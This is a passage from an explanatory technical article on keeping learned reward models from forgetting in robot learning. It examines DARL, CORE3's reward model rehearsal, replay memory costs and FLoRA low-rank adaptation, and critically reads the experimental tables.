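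To prevent this, DARL hides information about the next state from the discriminator. One encoder compresses the state and another compresses the action, and the discriminator receives only the two resulting codes. Another network predicts the next state from these codes. The encoders are trained so that its predictions fit the true next state no better than one picked at random from the data. This reduces an upper bound on the mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much the codes reveal about that state. A weight, η, sets how much this goal matters relative to the discriminator's accuracy.

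### Transfer to changed gravity

Luo and colleagues revised the paper in 2024. In the 2022 version, they tested DARL on four simulated walking and running robots, using eight demonstrations for each from a policy trained on the true reward. They learned a reward under normal gravity, then used it to train new policies under gravity ranging from about half to nearly twice the Earth's.

They measured reward consistency, the share of policy updates where the learned and true rewards agree on whether the policy got better or worse. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

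| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with replay of all past behaviour | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| VAIL, which limits the information the discriminator uses | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial IRL with a reward on states only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The measure has a weakness, because each reward is judged on the policies it trained. If a reward produces steady improvement, most of the policy's updates are easy to rank, whereas the performance of a policy that has stopped improving rises and falls by small amounts that are hard to rank. The returns are therefore more informative. Policies trained on DARL's reward earned returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster. Luo and colleagues report that the other adversarial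 rewards failed to train a policy, which would include VAIL's reward on Hopper, despite its consistency of 0.87.

The failed rewards all came from successful training runs. In the original environments, GAIL's own policies matched or nearly matched the expert on every robot. On Ant, for example, GAIL's policy had a return of 2,968, compared with the expert's 2,958. McKinney and colleagues warned about this pattern.

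DARL's reward could retrain a policy to expert level in the original environments except on Hopper, where setting η to zero worked better. When the researchers changed joint damping as well as gravity, new policies for Ant did much worse than reusing GAIL's old policy. The best η also varied from 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d to 1 for Ant, so it would be hard to choose without measuring the true reward.

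### Forgetting or other causes

The transfer results alone can't show how much of GAIL's failure was due to forgetting, because DARL differs from GAIL in two ways: it uses an ensemble and it hides the dynamics. The ablations, which remove or vary one part at a time, partly separate these effects. With η at zero, DARL keeps the ensemble but no longer hides the dynamics. On HalfCheetah, this version could train a new policy in the original environment but not under changed gravity, so hiding the dynamics matters for transfer. GAIL's reward, which has neither part, failed even in the original environment, where the dynamics had not changed, so something else was wrong with it.

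The ensemble fixed that problem, and larger ensembles generally worked better on HalfCheetah, the only robot for which the researchers varied how often they saved a copy of the discriminator. But averaging many classifiers also smooths out their individual errors, even if none of them has forgotten anything. The researchers did not separate these two effects, which they could have done by averaging 100 discriminators from the end of training. If forgetting is the main problem, that ensemble should do much worse than one drawn from the whole run.

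GAIL with replay is a more direct test because its discriminator keeps training on behaviour from every stage. Replay raised consistency on three robots but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.33 on HalfCheetah, where the researchers had demonstrated forgetting. But the scores were measured under changed gravity, and this version of GAIL does not account for the dynamics, so its remaining gap to DARL is weak evidence about forgetting.

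Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, provide better evidence on this question. They also found that retraining on the final reward of a standard adversarial method works poorly in the same environment. They tested three changes: a buffer of all past behaviour, to stop the discriminator forgetting; occasional resets of the policy to a random one, so that the discriminator sees beginners again; and five learners with a discriminator each, whose rewards they average. For Ant, they measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards:

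| Method | One learner and discriminator | Five of each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The buffer helped in both columns, which supports the claim that forgetting does damage. Averaging helped too, even though the five discriminators were all of the same age. This suggests that part of DARL's improvement may also come from averaging alone. (The figures for a single learner are imprecise, with standard errors of up to about 0.16.)

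Resets made the largest difference. Removing them from the full method with five learners cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.25, while removing the buffer cut it only to 0.57. A reset policy may reach states that no earlier policy visited, which the discriminator never learned about and so could not have forgotten. But a reset policy also repeats earlier errors, which retrains the discriminator on them much as replay does. Resets therefore address both unfamiliar states and forgetting, and the experiment does not show how much each problem contributed. A larger reward network did not help, so the network was probably not too small to represent the reward.

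Older IRL methods largely avoid this problem because they train the policy to completion each time they change the reward. ELIRL does this when it fits each task's initial estimate. GAIL saves computation by improving the policy only slightly between updates, so its training never tests whether the current reward could train a policy from scratch. NEAR fixes the reward before policy training starts, which rules out forgetting during that training.

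### A recent discriminator with a short memory

Discriminators now train much larger robot policies. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses one to improve a pretrained seven-billion-parameter policy that puts objects on a plate in simulation. The discriminator compares the robot's eight joint positions with those recorded from a stronger policy, and its replay covers only the robot's last four batches of behaviour. The share of trials in which the robot succeeded at some point rose from 26.2% to 76.6%.

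That figure describes the policy, and Zhu and Wang did not train a second policy on the final reward. With only four batches in its memory, the discriminator could easily have lost its ability to judge early behaviour. Their earlier experiments also show that a discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a reward. One discriminator was right almost 99.8% of the time, yet the policy trained on it succeeded in only 25.4% of trials, no better than before training.

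### One discriminator for several related tasks

Liu and Zhang share a discriminator between tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, consider a robot that has between 2 and 25 demonstrations of a new task and 200 of each of several related ones. It can practise only the new task. Their method, Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL (MPG), is not an extension of DARL, and its reward has two parts:

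reward = d(s, a) + λ × (p(s) − p(s′))

The first part, d, is the output of the discriminator, which takes a full demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert would take that action in the demonstrated task. Its positive examples pair a demonstration with expert actions from the same task, and its negative examples are expert actions from other tasks and the robot's own behaviour. Because the demonstration identifies the task, one network can score the same action differently in different tasks.

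The second part measures progress back towards expert behaviour. The function p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state, and s′ is the state after the action. Training sets p to 0 at expert states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, but p may fall by no more than 0.001 in a single step. With λ at 100, a step towards expert behaviour therefore earns up to about 0.1. This guides the robot where the discriminator only classifies its behaviour as non-expert.

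On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, MPG succeeded in 81.2% of trials on average, 24.7 percentage points above the average from taking the strongest baseline on each task. MPG had the best average on eight of the nine tasks, but some results varied widely between training runs. For locking a door, it succeeded in 57.6% of trials, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 31.8 points, and the next best method reached 52.0%.

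Both parts of the reward contributed. Without the related tasks' demonstrations, MPG did about as well in most environments as with the progress measure alone, so the discriminator's benefit came mainly from those demonstrations. Freezing a discriminator protects it from forgetting but also preserves any errors it has. A baseline that trained a similar discriminator on demonstrations and then froze it averaged only 14.6%, because the policy exploited its errors.

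MPG learns its tasks together, so every update of the discriminator can draw on demonstrations of all the tasks, including the new one. Liu and Zhang train a policy only for the new task and do not test the reward on the related ones afterwards, so their results do not measure backward transfer. They also state that the finished reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, because it was learned alongside the first policy. A robot that kept this reward would therefore face the same difficulty as one that kept GAIL's, even if it never learned another task.

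## Replaying old objectives with stored reward models

DARL's saved discriminators are useful only after training ends, when a new robot needs a reward. A stored reward can also help while a robot is still learning, through a form of replay in which it scores the robot's new behaviour against an old objective.

In reinforcement learning, the usual unit of replay is a single step of experience. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, write it as (s, a, r, s′), for state, action, reward and next state. Most agents keep these steps in a buffer that discards the oldest first. In the parking experiments of *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the buffer held a million steps and the agent trained on each manoeuvre for 500,000, so it began to lose its data on the first manoeuvre when it started the third.

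Isele and Cosgun added a small long-term memory and compared four rules for choosing which steps to keep: those whose value the agent had predicted badly, those with large returns, a random sample of everything so far, or those that covered as many different states as possible. To sample randomly without knowing how much data is still to come, the agent gives each step a random number and keeps the steps with the highest numbers. After 100,000 steps, a memory with room for 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing any given step. Random sampling prevented catastrophic forgetting and worked best in all three test domains, which included simulated driving through road junctions. Covering more states worked better in one case, where the task with less training was more important.

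Replay also works with demonstrations. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, which mixes a stored subset of old demonstrations into the training data for each new task.

### The missing labels

A stored step contains the reward for what the robot did at the time, but not the reward that the same objective would give to something the robot does later. For example, a robot might first learn to carry drinks smoothly, with a reward only for smoothness, and then learn to carry them quickly, with a reward only for speed.

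| | Reward for smoothness | Reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Old, slow runs | Recorded | Missing |
| New, fast runs | Missing | Recorded |

A resident who wants her drink to arrive both smoothly and quickly needs a robot that can balance smoothness against speed. To learn that balance, the robot needs both rewards for the same run, but no run has both. A stored reward model for smoothness would help because it could score the new runs, while storing more old runs would still leave each run with only one reward.

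### How CORE3 works

*Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CORE3, a method built on this idea. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives one reward per objective at each step. The user supplies weights that add up to 1, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of the rewards. Li and colleagues call these weights the user's preference, but the user states them directly, so the agent never has to infer them.

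In the continual version, each task has its own set of objectives. The agent knows when the task changes and receives rewards only for the current objectives, but it has to perform well on every objective it has encountered. In the paper's example, a self-driving car loses the sensor used to reward it for staying in the middle lane, but some passengers still want it to stay there.

CORE3 uses two networks that grow with the number of objectives. The first, the Q-network, estimates the total future reward that an action will bring, separately for each objective. It has a shared body and a small output layer, or head, for each objective. The list of weights gets longer as objectives arrive, so a recurrent network first compresses it to a fixed length. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of estimates. For robots with continuous actions, a separate policy network learns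 to maximise that sum. The Q-network minimises the average of this loss over stored steps:

L(Q) = ‖ r̂ + γ Q⁻(s′, a′, ω) − Q(s, a, ω) ‖

Here ω is the list of weights, a′ is the next action, γ is the discount factor, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target steady. The list r̂ must contain a reward for every objective so far, including those that the environment no longer rewards.

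The second network, the reward model, fills in the missing entries. An encoder turns the state and action into a code, one head per objective predicts a reward from that code, and another head predicts the next state. Its loss is:

L(R) = ‖ s′ − predicted s′ ‖ + ‖ r − predicted r ‖

The second term covers only the current task's objectives, because the environment supplies no other rewards. After the first task, each update changes the encoder, the next-state head and the reward heads for the current objectives, while the other reward heads stay fixed.

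For each new task, CORE3 goes through these steps:

1. Empty the buffer, and add heads to both networks for any new objectives.
2. Draw random weights over all objectives so far, act on them, and store the resulting steps with the environment's rewards.
3. Update the reward model on those rewards and next states.
4. Take a sample of stored steps and fill in the missing rewards with the reward model's predictions.
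5. Update the Q-network, and the policy network if there is one, on the completed rewards.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the task ends, then test the agent on every objective so far.

CORE3 keeps no old experience, because its buffer is empty at the start of each task. The random weights in step 2 include old objectives, so the agent continues to practise them using predicted rewards instead of true ones.

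### Four sequences of objectives

Li and colleagues tested CORE3 in four simulated environments. In Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent descends a binary tree to a fruit that contains six nutrients, each of which is an objective. A gridworld has five goal positions. The other two environments use simulated robots with continuous control. The four-legged Ant's five objectives are saving energy and moving in each of four directions. The one-legged Hopper's objectives are saving energy, moving forwards, moving backwards, jumping high and staying low. Each sequence had five tasks with two objectives each. Each task lasted 100,000 steps in Fruit Tree Navigation and 500,000 in the other environments.

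The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of returns above a fixed reference point that the agent's solutions match or exceed. With two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), a solution with returns of 3 and 2 covers a rectangle of area 6, and adding a solution with returns of 1 and 4 raises the total to 8. A higher hypervolume means that the agent can offer better trade-offs to users with different weights.

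Backward transfer is the relative change in hypervolume on an old task's objectives, averaged over all later stages of training. A value of −0.40 means an average hypervolume loss of 40%. The table gives the mean of five runs.

| Method | Fruit tree | Gridworld | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE3 without rehearsal | −0.12 | −0.44 | −0.27 | −0.40 |
| EWC, which penalises changes to the agent's parameters | −0.14 | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.37 |
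| CLEAR, which replays steps from all earlier tasks | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| CORE3 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CORE3 with the true old rewards | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The ablation in the first row keeps the growing Q-network but ignores objectives whose rewards have disappeared. It forgot more than CORE3 in every environment, so separate output heads were not enough to protect the old objectives. On one Ant task, the ablated agent lost about half of its return for moving in one direction after that reward disappeared, while CORE3 continued to improve.

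CORE3's lead over CLEAR, the best baseline, is smaller than the 171% on hypervolume that Li and colleagues report. That figure is CORE3's average improvement over the ablated agent (293%) minus CLEAR's (122%). Dividing CORE3's average hypervolume by CLEAR's gives a lead of 77%, and most of it comes from Hopper, where CLEAR's runs varied enormously. Across the other three environments, the lead is about 10%. However, CORE3 achieved this without storing any old steps, while CLEAR kept data from every task.

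Each sequence had ten places but only five or six objectives, so some objectives must also have reappeared. When one did, the environment supplied its true reward again, which could have reversed forgetting in both the reward model and the agent. The ablated agent also received these rewards again, so comparing the two agents is still fair. But the positive backward transfer on Ant and Hopper may partly reflect this extra training.

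These scores measure the agent's behaviour and test the reward model only indirectly, through the comparison with true rewards. CORE3 came close to that upper bound in most environments. The largest gap in backward transfer was on Ant (0.11 against 0.34), which suggests that prediction errors hurt performance there, although the results varied considerably between runs.

### Simulator rewards and human judgements

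The simulator supplied every reward label in these experiments, giving an exact number at each step for how far the robot moved or how much energy it used. The results show that an agent can retain objectives it received in this form, but not that it can retain preferences learned from people.

Human comparisons are fewer and noisier, and they can also produce rewards on different scales. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses consistently produces larger reward differences than someone whose choices vary. Equal weights might therefore not give equal influence to two reward heads learned from different people or in different months. CORE3 avoids this problem because the designers of each environment fixed the units in advance.

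*Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (Churamani, Checker and colleagues, 2024) used replay with human labels. Its data came from *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), which had already treated the problem as lifelong learning. Crowd workers rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it would be for a robot to do each of eight things, such as vacuuming or carrying a drink, in about 1,000 computer-generated living-room scenes. Churamani and colleagues split the scenes into two tasks, according to whether the robot would act within a circle around it or in the direction of an arrow.

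Their method trains a generator to produce features resembling those of old scenes. The rating model labels these features itself, then trains on them alongside the new scenes and their human ratings. This method gave the best results in their continual learning evaluations. This is evidence that replay can help a model keep human judgements, but no robot used the predicted ratings to choose its actions. CORE3's experiments, by contrast, test behaviour but include no human judgements.

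### How replay preserves a mistake

A reward model in CORE3 learns from the behaviour the agent produced while an objective's reward was available, and then has to score whatever the agent does later. Suppose the drinks robot learned about smoothness from slow runs. It now compares a slow run with a fast one, giving equal weight to speed and smoothness. The model underestimates how much a fast run will spill:

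| | Speed reward | Predicted smoothness | True smoothness | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow run | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fast run | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The robot chooses the fast run, which the true rewards rank lower. The environment no longer gives a reward for smoothness, so the spills don't correct the reward model. Each round of rehearsal then trains the policy further towards the mistake, and the robot retains an objective that was never right for fast runs.

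Li and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. Let δ be the largest error in any predicted reward, over all states, actions and objectives. The best policy under the predicted rewards then falls short of the best policy under the true ones by at most:

2δ / (1 − γ)

If every true reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is about 100. An error of 0.1 then allows a loss of up to 20, and an error of 0.01 a loss of up to 2. The bound is hard to use because δ covers errors in states that the agent had never visited when the reward was available. Testing the model on old data would miss those errors, and the new data contain no true rewards.

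The old predictions can also drift, because CORE3 freezes the heads for absent objectives but continues to train the encoder that feeds them. The same state and action can then produce a different encoding and therefore a different reward. In Nijjer's experiment with a frozen policy, the policy's score on its old task fell to 0.07 or less in all three runs when the network beneath it continued to train. CORE3's encoder may change less, because the robot's body, its surroundings and the target of the next-state loss stay the same across tasks.

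CORE3 also trains several reward models and combines them. On Hopper, five models worked better than fewer, and ten gave no clear further gain. But an ensemble does little to correct an error that all its networks share. For example, networks trained only on slow runs may all underestimate the spills from fast ones.

Even a sound reward predictor can lead to bad rehearsal if the agent uses it wrongly. Nijjer's agent rehearsed old tasks by imagining short trajectories, scoring them and copying the best quarter. In a task with lava, almost all imagined trajectories ended within the 15-step limit, but the scoring rule kept adding value after they ended. As a result, between 10% and 38% of the copied trajectories led into the lava. With a corrected rule, the agent passed this task in 95%, 100% and 67% of later evaluations in the three runs, up from 27%, 19% and 42%. Nijjer also introduced an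 offline check that labels imagined trajectories by their outcomes and measures whether the scoring rule ranks the successful ones first. A robot could run a similar check on a stored reward model before rehearsal if it had kept some labelled examples.

Long-term value estimates are another source of error. *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with A Life-Long World Model* (2023) found that training on replayed data could make these estimates too high. To correct this, its method keeps a copy of the value model from the previous task and uses it to compute a more conservative target.

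*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and avoids using value estimates on old tasks. Its robots learn assembly tasks in sequence, using a small policy network that refines the actions of a pretrained model. The network that estimates value learns only from the current task. The robot keeps a few episodes from old tasks and trains the policy to reproduce the actions that policy would have taken in them before the new task began.

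On three simulated tasks (inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut), success on earlier tasks fell by 6.5 percentage points on average. When the researchers replayed the same number of episodes with the usual reinforcement learning objective, it fell by 51.8 points, more than the 42.7 points without replay. The rewards in the stored episodes were correct, so reward errors cannot explain the loss. Kim and colleagues attribute it to unreliable value estimates on old tasks. CORE3 may be less vulnerable because it updates its estimates for old objectives on a lot of new experience, but it still depends on those estimates being accurate.

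Copying old actions also has a drawback, because it preserves what the robot did but not why. If the resident moves her armchair, copied actions may take the robot along its old route, while a reward for keeping a distance from people can guide it to a new one.

Old data can also become wrong because the world has changed. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) studied simulated robots whose dynamics changed during learning. Discarding old data helped after large, permanent changes but hurt when the earlier dynamics returned. A similar choice arises when a resident changes her mind about how quickly she wants her tea. Rehearsing the old reward would keep the robot following a preference she has dropped, but deleting it would lose her usual preference if she wanted her tea quickly only that morning.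 Yang and colleagues estimate the size of a change in dynamics from the robot's own interaction data, but that data would not by itself reveal that the resident had changed her mind.

### What each kind of memory costs

A robot that learns from people could keep its raw comparisons, its trajectories or only its reward model. In the format that Marta and colleagues use, a comparison consists of two short segments of behaviour and a label. The following illustrative estimates assume segments of 50 steps and 4 bytes per number, with 20 numbers for the state and 7 for the action. The camera version stores one uncompressed colour image of 128 by 128 pixels per step. The reward networks each have about 73,000 parameters in the state version and 5 million in the camera version.

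| Stored for one task | State measurements | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comparisons | 11 MB | 4.9 GB |
| 500,000 steps of experience | 56 MB | 25 GB |
| Five reward networks | 1.5 MB | 100 MB |

The reward networks also grow slowly, because each new objective needs only another head. With state measurements, all three options fit easily on a modern robot, so storage is a weak reason to discard human comparisons. Saving storage matters much more with images. CORE3 still needs a full buffer for the current task, and it uses more computation because its networks must run on every sampled step.

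The options also differ in what the robot can do with them later. With raw comparisons, it can train a new reward model from scratch, fit old and new choices together (co-training) or check whether the current model still predicts the old choices. Unlabelled trajectories provide realistic behaviour to score but don't record what the person preferred. A reward model can score new behaviour, but it can't be used on its own to check whether those scores are right. A robot could keep both the model for rehearsal and a hundred or so comparisons as a test set, which would need about a tenth of the storage of the full thousand comparisons.

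Small samples can be enough for some purposes. Kim and colleagues found that keeping 100 episodes per task, roughly 3% of the buffer, reduced the average loss on earlier tasks to 4.0 points, from 10.7 with 10 episodes. Keeping 200 did not reduce it further. But these episodes were used to preserve actions, and a reward model may need a different sample, such as a coreset chosen to represent the full data.

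Other recent methods compress the trajectories. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) stores compact codes for what the robot saw and was told, and reconstructs the remaining inputs during replay. *RIFAR* (2026) keeps short contexts from old demonstrations and regenerates the rest with a model that predicts both images and actions. It discards trajectories whose actions and images don't match, then prioritizes the remaining ones on which the policy's actions have changed most since it began the new task. This screening removes physically inconsistent trajectories, but it can keep consistent ones that don't reflect what the person wanted.

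### Preferences in recent replay research

Little of the research since CORE3 concerns rewards learned from people. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field as "vastly understudied" and address one of CORE3's limits, its reliance on weighted sums. A passenger may want a car to reach a certain level of comfort before it gains any speed, which no fixed set of weights can express. Their method describes the user's wishes with a grid of values and uses it to adjust the strength of the connections in a single policy network. The agent keeps no growing memory of earlier users' wishes. But the rewards for all objectives remain available throughout, so the method does not have to recover a missing reward.

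The closest parallel in robotics to reward model rehearsal is the work of Hong and colleagues, in which a frozen recogniser supplies missing preference labels for demonstrations of a new task. Like CORE3's reward model, the recogniser applies what the robot learned earlier to new data, so errors on unfamiliar behaviour are again the main risk. Across five kinds of preference in simulation, it labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. Shuffling the labels removed their benefit, so their accuracy mattered, not just having preference words in the instructions.

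They also tested the method on a real arm, moving from carrying objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl around one, and from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested preference in 37 of 40 trials (92.5%), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) after ordinary fine-tuning. The recogniser identifies styles, such as a direct shot or a bank shot, but does not rank them, and it can only recognise styles from its original list. It also needs new demonstrations that contain those styles, whereas a reward model could in principle train a robot to produce behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

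None of these robot studies takes a reward model learned from human comparisons, rehearses it through a sequence of tasks, and then tests both the old reward and the behaviour it produces. CORE3's procedure would need few changes for such a test. The current person's comparisons would train the current reward head, and held-out comparisons from earlier people would test whether the older heads still predicted those people's choices.

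## Adapting a robot to a new preference: full fine-tuning against low-rank updates

A robot that still has its reward model but not the comparisons used to train it can still learn a new preference if the model is trained further on new comparisons. Marta and colleagues studied this step with one existing reward model and one new preference at a time. They call it style adaptation because the robot should keep doing its original task but in a different way.

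In the researchers' main example, a simulated arm has learned to close a drawer, and a user wants it closed from the right. The researchers generated 200 comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right over the left, and fine-tuned the whole reward model on them. They then scored a large sample of states and actions from the original policy. The fine-tuned model gave a high reward only in a narrow region and had lost much of the original reward elsewhere. A policy trained on it avoids the left side, as the user wanted, but may no longer close the drawer, and might push the table from the right instead.

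Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. No comparison indicated that closing the drawer had stopped mattering. But if the drawer closes in both halves of a comparison, the label contains no information about the value of closing it, and a model can fit the label by rewarding any position on the right.

### A small correction to frozen weights

The proposed remedy, FLoRA, borrows low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique for fine-tuning large language models cheaply. Each layer of the reward network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, ψ0. FLoRA freezes ψ0 and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

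output = ψ0 x + ψB ψA x

The matrix ψA compresses the input to r numbers, and ψB expands them to the size of the layer's output. Training on the new comparisons changes only ψA and ψB. Marta and colleagues set r, the rank of the correction, to 16. Their reward network has hidden layers of 256 units, so a full matrix between two of them has 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. ψA and ψB have 256 × 16 = 4,096 weights each, or 8,192 together, an eighth as many as the full matrix.

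At the start, ψA holds random numbers and ψB holds only zeros. Their product is zero, so the adapted model initially gives every behaviour the same reward as the original model. Setting both matrices to zero would also achieve this, but then neither would change during training, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other.

Because the update has rank 16, the correction at each layer depends on only 16 directions of a 256-dimensional input. Two inputs that differ only in the other 240 directions receive the same correction at that layer. This makes fitting the quirks of individual comparisons harder but not impossible, since the 8,192 adjustable numbers per layer still far outnumber the 200 comparisons.

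Freezing ψ0 preserves the stored model but not necessarily the reward that the robot uses. In the earlier example of the hot drink and the ringing phone, training on the phone moved the weights on speed and nearness from (−1, −2) to (1.09, −0.95). If the robot had frozen the old weights and learned the change separately, the correction would have been (2.09, 1.05). The two would add up to the same weights as before, so the robot would still rush past the resident with hot tea. Limiting the correction to a low rank wouldn't help either, because a single row of weights already has the lowest possible rank. However, the robot could switch the correction off, which would restore the old reward exactly without any old data. The adapted reward would still have to be tested on the original task with the correction switched on.

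### Six simulated tasks

Three of the tests were closing a drawer, pressing a button, and pressing a button behind a wall, all from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The new preference in these tests penalised the arm for being on the left. In the other three, a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot had to move about, and the new preference was for holding the body or head higher.

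Marta and colleagues trained the original reward models on 500 comparisons for each moving robot, 5,000 for the drawer and 20,000 for each button task. Adaptation then used between 20 and 100 new comparisons for the moving robots, and 200 or 400 for the arm. A program chose the better of two 50-step segments, and chose wrongly about 10% of the time. The policies trained from scratch while the reward model was adapting, with five random seeds per condition. This is a harder test than continuing with a policy already trained on the task, but it is not quite the retraining test that McKinney and colleagues recommend, because the reward was still changing.

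The experiments compared FLoRA with three other methods. The first was full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The second was *SURF* (2022), which creates more training data from a small set of labels. The reward model labels more pairs of segments when it is confident enough (above 99% in these experiments), and SURF crops labelled segments to make new ones with the same label. The third, co-training, mixed the new comparisons with the original data set, which the other methods did not have.

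The table gives the returns for the drawer. The style return is a penalty, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| New comparisons | Return measured | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Original task | 3576 ± 927 | 3506 ± 581 | 2432 ± 1012 | 2971 ± 854 |
| 200 | New style | −94 ± 41 | −126 ± 21 | −29 ± 20 | −18 ± 15 |
| 400 | Original task | 4622 ± 59 | 4203 ± 403 | 3663 ± 361 | 3412 ± 991 |
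| 400 | New style | −3.9 ± 2.1 | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −3.0 ± 2.3 | −10.7 ± 5.4 |

With 400 comparisons, FLoRA kept much more of the original return than full fine-tuning did, and its average return on the new style was also better. With 200 comparisons, FLoRA's original return was still higher on average, but the error ranges overlap widely. Its style return was clearly worse than that of full fine-tuning, with no overlap in the error ranges. With few comparisons, FLoRA may have protected the old task partly by learning less of the new preference.

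However, FLoRA had a higher return on the original task than full fine-tuning in all twelve settings (six tasks, each with two amounts of data), and a higher style score in eight. Full fine-tuning did the most damage on the button task with 200 comparisons, where it earned an original return of 210, compared with 1,044 for FLoRA. The fully fine-tuned robot often failed to reach the button, which also ruined its style score. Compared with SURF, FLoRA had a higher original return in eight settings, a lower one in three, and the same in one.

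Marta and colleagues added SURF's extra labels to FLoRA. The combination had a higher original return than either method alone in all twelve settings, and a higher style return than plain FLoRA in ten. SURF's extra labels and FLoRA's restricted correction appear to address different parts of the problem.

Two details of the design make these results less informative about forgetting. The program that labelled the comparisons picked the segment with the higher sum of original and style rewards, so the new data contained information about the old task. In the drawer task, original returns run into the thousands and style penalties reach only about a hundred. If the program added them in their raw units, the original reward determined most of the labels. Labels from a real user who says only which side she prefers would contain much less information about the old task, and so would protect less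 against forgetting. The difference in scale also affects the headline result, that FLoRA's combined reward for the drawer was 19.46% higher on average than its competitors', because a sum of 3,576 and −94 mostly reflects the original return.

### Low rank or frozen layers

Marta and colleagues varied the rank from 2 to 32 on the cheetah and found that this made little difference. The strength of the correction mattered more. A stronger correction improved the style but reduced the return on the original task, so the designer can choose how to balance the old and new objectives but cannot avoid the trade-off.

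If the rank hardly matters, FLoRA may retain earlier preferences partly because it corrects only the hidden layers and leaves the final layer unchanged, while full fine-tuning can change every layer. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) separates the effect of low rank from that of freezing the output layer in language models. It trained models on Korean text and measured how much of their earlier ability they lost. Forgetting was modest with the usual low-rank set-up, which freezes the output layer. Training TinyLlama's output layer as well increased forgetting 16.3-fold, even though the corrections to the other layers were still low-rank.

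The result may not carry over to a robot's reward model. A language model's output layer has a separate row of weights for every token, and the paper traces forgetting to the rows for tokens that never appear in the new data. A reward model has a single output, so it has no such rows. The same control would still be easy to run on a robot's reward model by fine-tuning the hidden layers in full, freezing the last layer, and measuring how much of FLoRA's advantage remains.

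### Following a person and closing a real drawer

Marta and colleagues also tested the method on two physical robots. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, had learned in simulation to follow a person from any direction without walking into them. The new preference was to stay on one particular side. The researchers used 100 comparisons for training, again in simulation, then transferred each policy to the real robot without further training. A person stood at various points in a 3 m by 3 m room, and the robot made 20 attempts with each method.

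An attempt succeeded if Spot came within half a metre of the right position. Near collisions were cases where Spot's built-in safety system had to override the policy.

| | FLoRA | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Near collisions | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF had the highest success rate. But the original task also required the robot to avoid colliding with people, and in 8 of 20 attempts the robot trained with SURF would have walked into the person if the safety system had not intervened. The success rate measures whether the robot reached the newly preferred position, so it can stay high even if the robot no longer meets an older requirement. The near-collision rate would be just as misleading by itself, because it would be zero for a robot that never moved.

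With 20 attempts per method, the difference between 65% and 75% could easily be chance. The gap in near collisions, 2 against 8, is more suggestive but falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.065 on Fisher's exact test). Full fine-tuning's 10% success rate depends heavily on the half-metre cutoff. Its average distance was 0.61 metres, so its 18 failures missed the cutoff by less than 18 centimetres on average. SURF's average distance is harder to explain, because if 15 attempts ended within half a metre, the other five must have averaged at least three metres, the full width of the room. Either those attempts went very badly or one of the figures is wrong.

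In the second test, a robot arm trained on 200 comparisons in simulation had to close a real drawer slowly. The averages cover six attempts per method.

| | FLoRA | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance pushed | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Speed of the arm | 0.018 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.023 m/s |

No method closed the drawer. The researchers attribute this to its spring mechanism, which behaved differently from the simulated one. FLoRA's arm pushed the drawer furthest and moved most slowly, so it did best on both the task and the preference. The fine-tuned arm moved more slowly than SURF's, so by that measure it had learned more of the preference, but it pushed the drawer only half a millimetre.

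Neither test included co-training. In both, a program answered the comparisons. Marta and colleagues report that they saw no difference when they answered the comparisons themselves, which is some reassurance about the labels, though they knew exactly what the robot was meant to learn.

### The distance between two rewards

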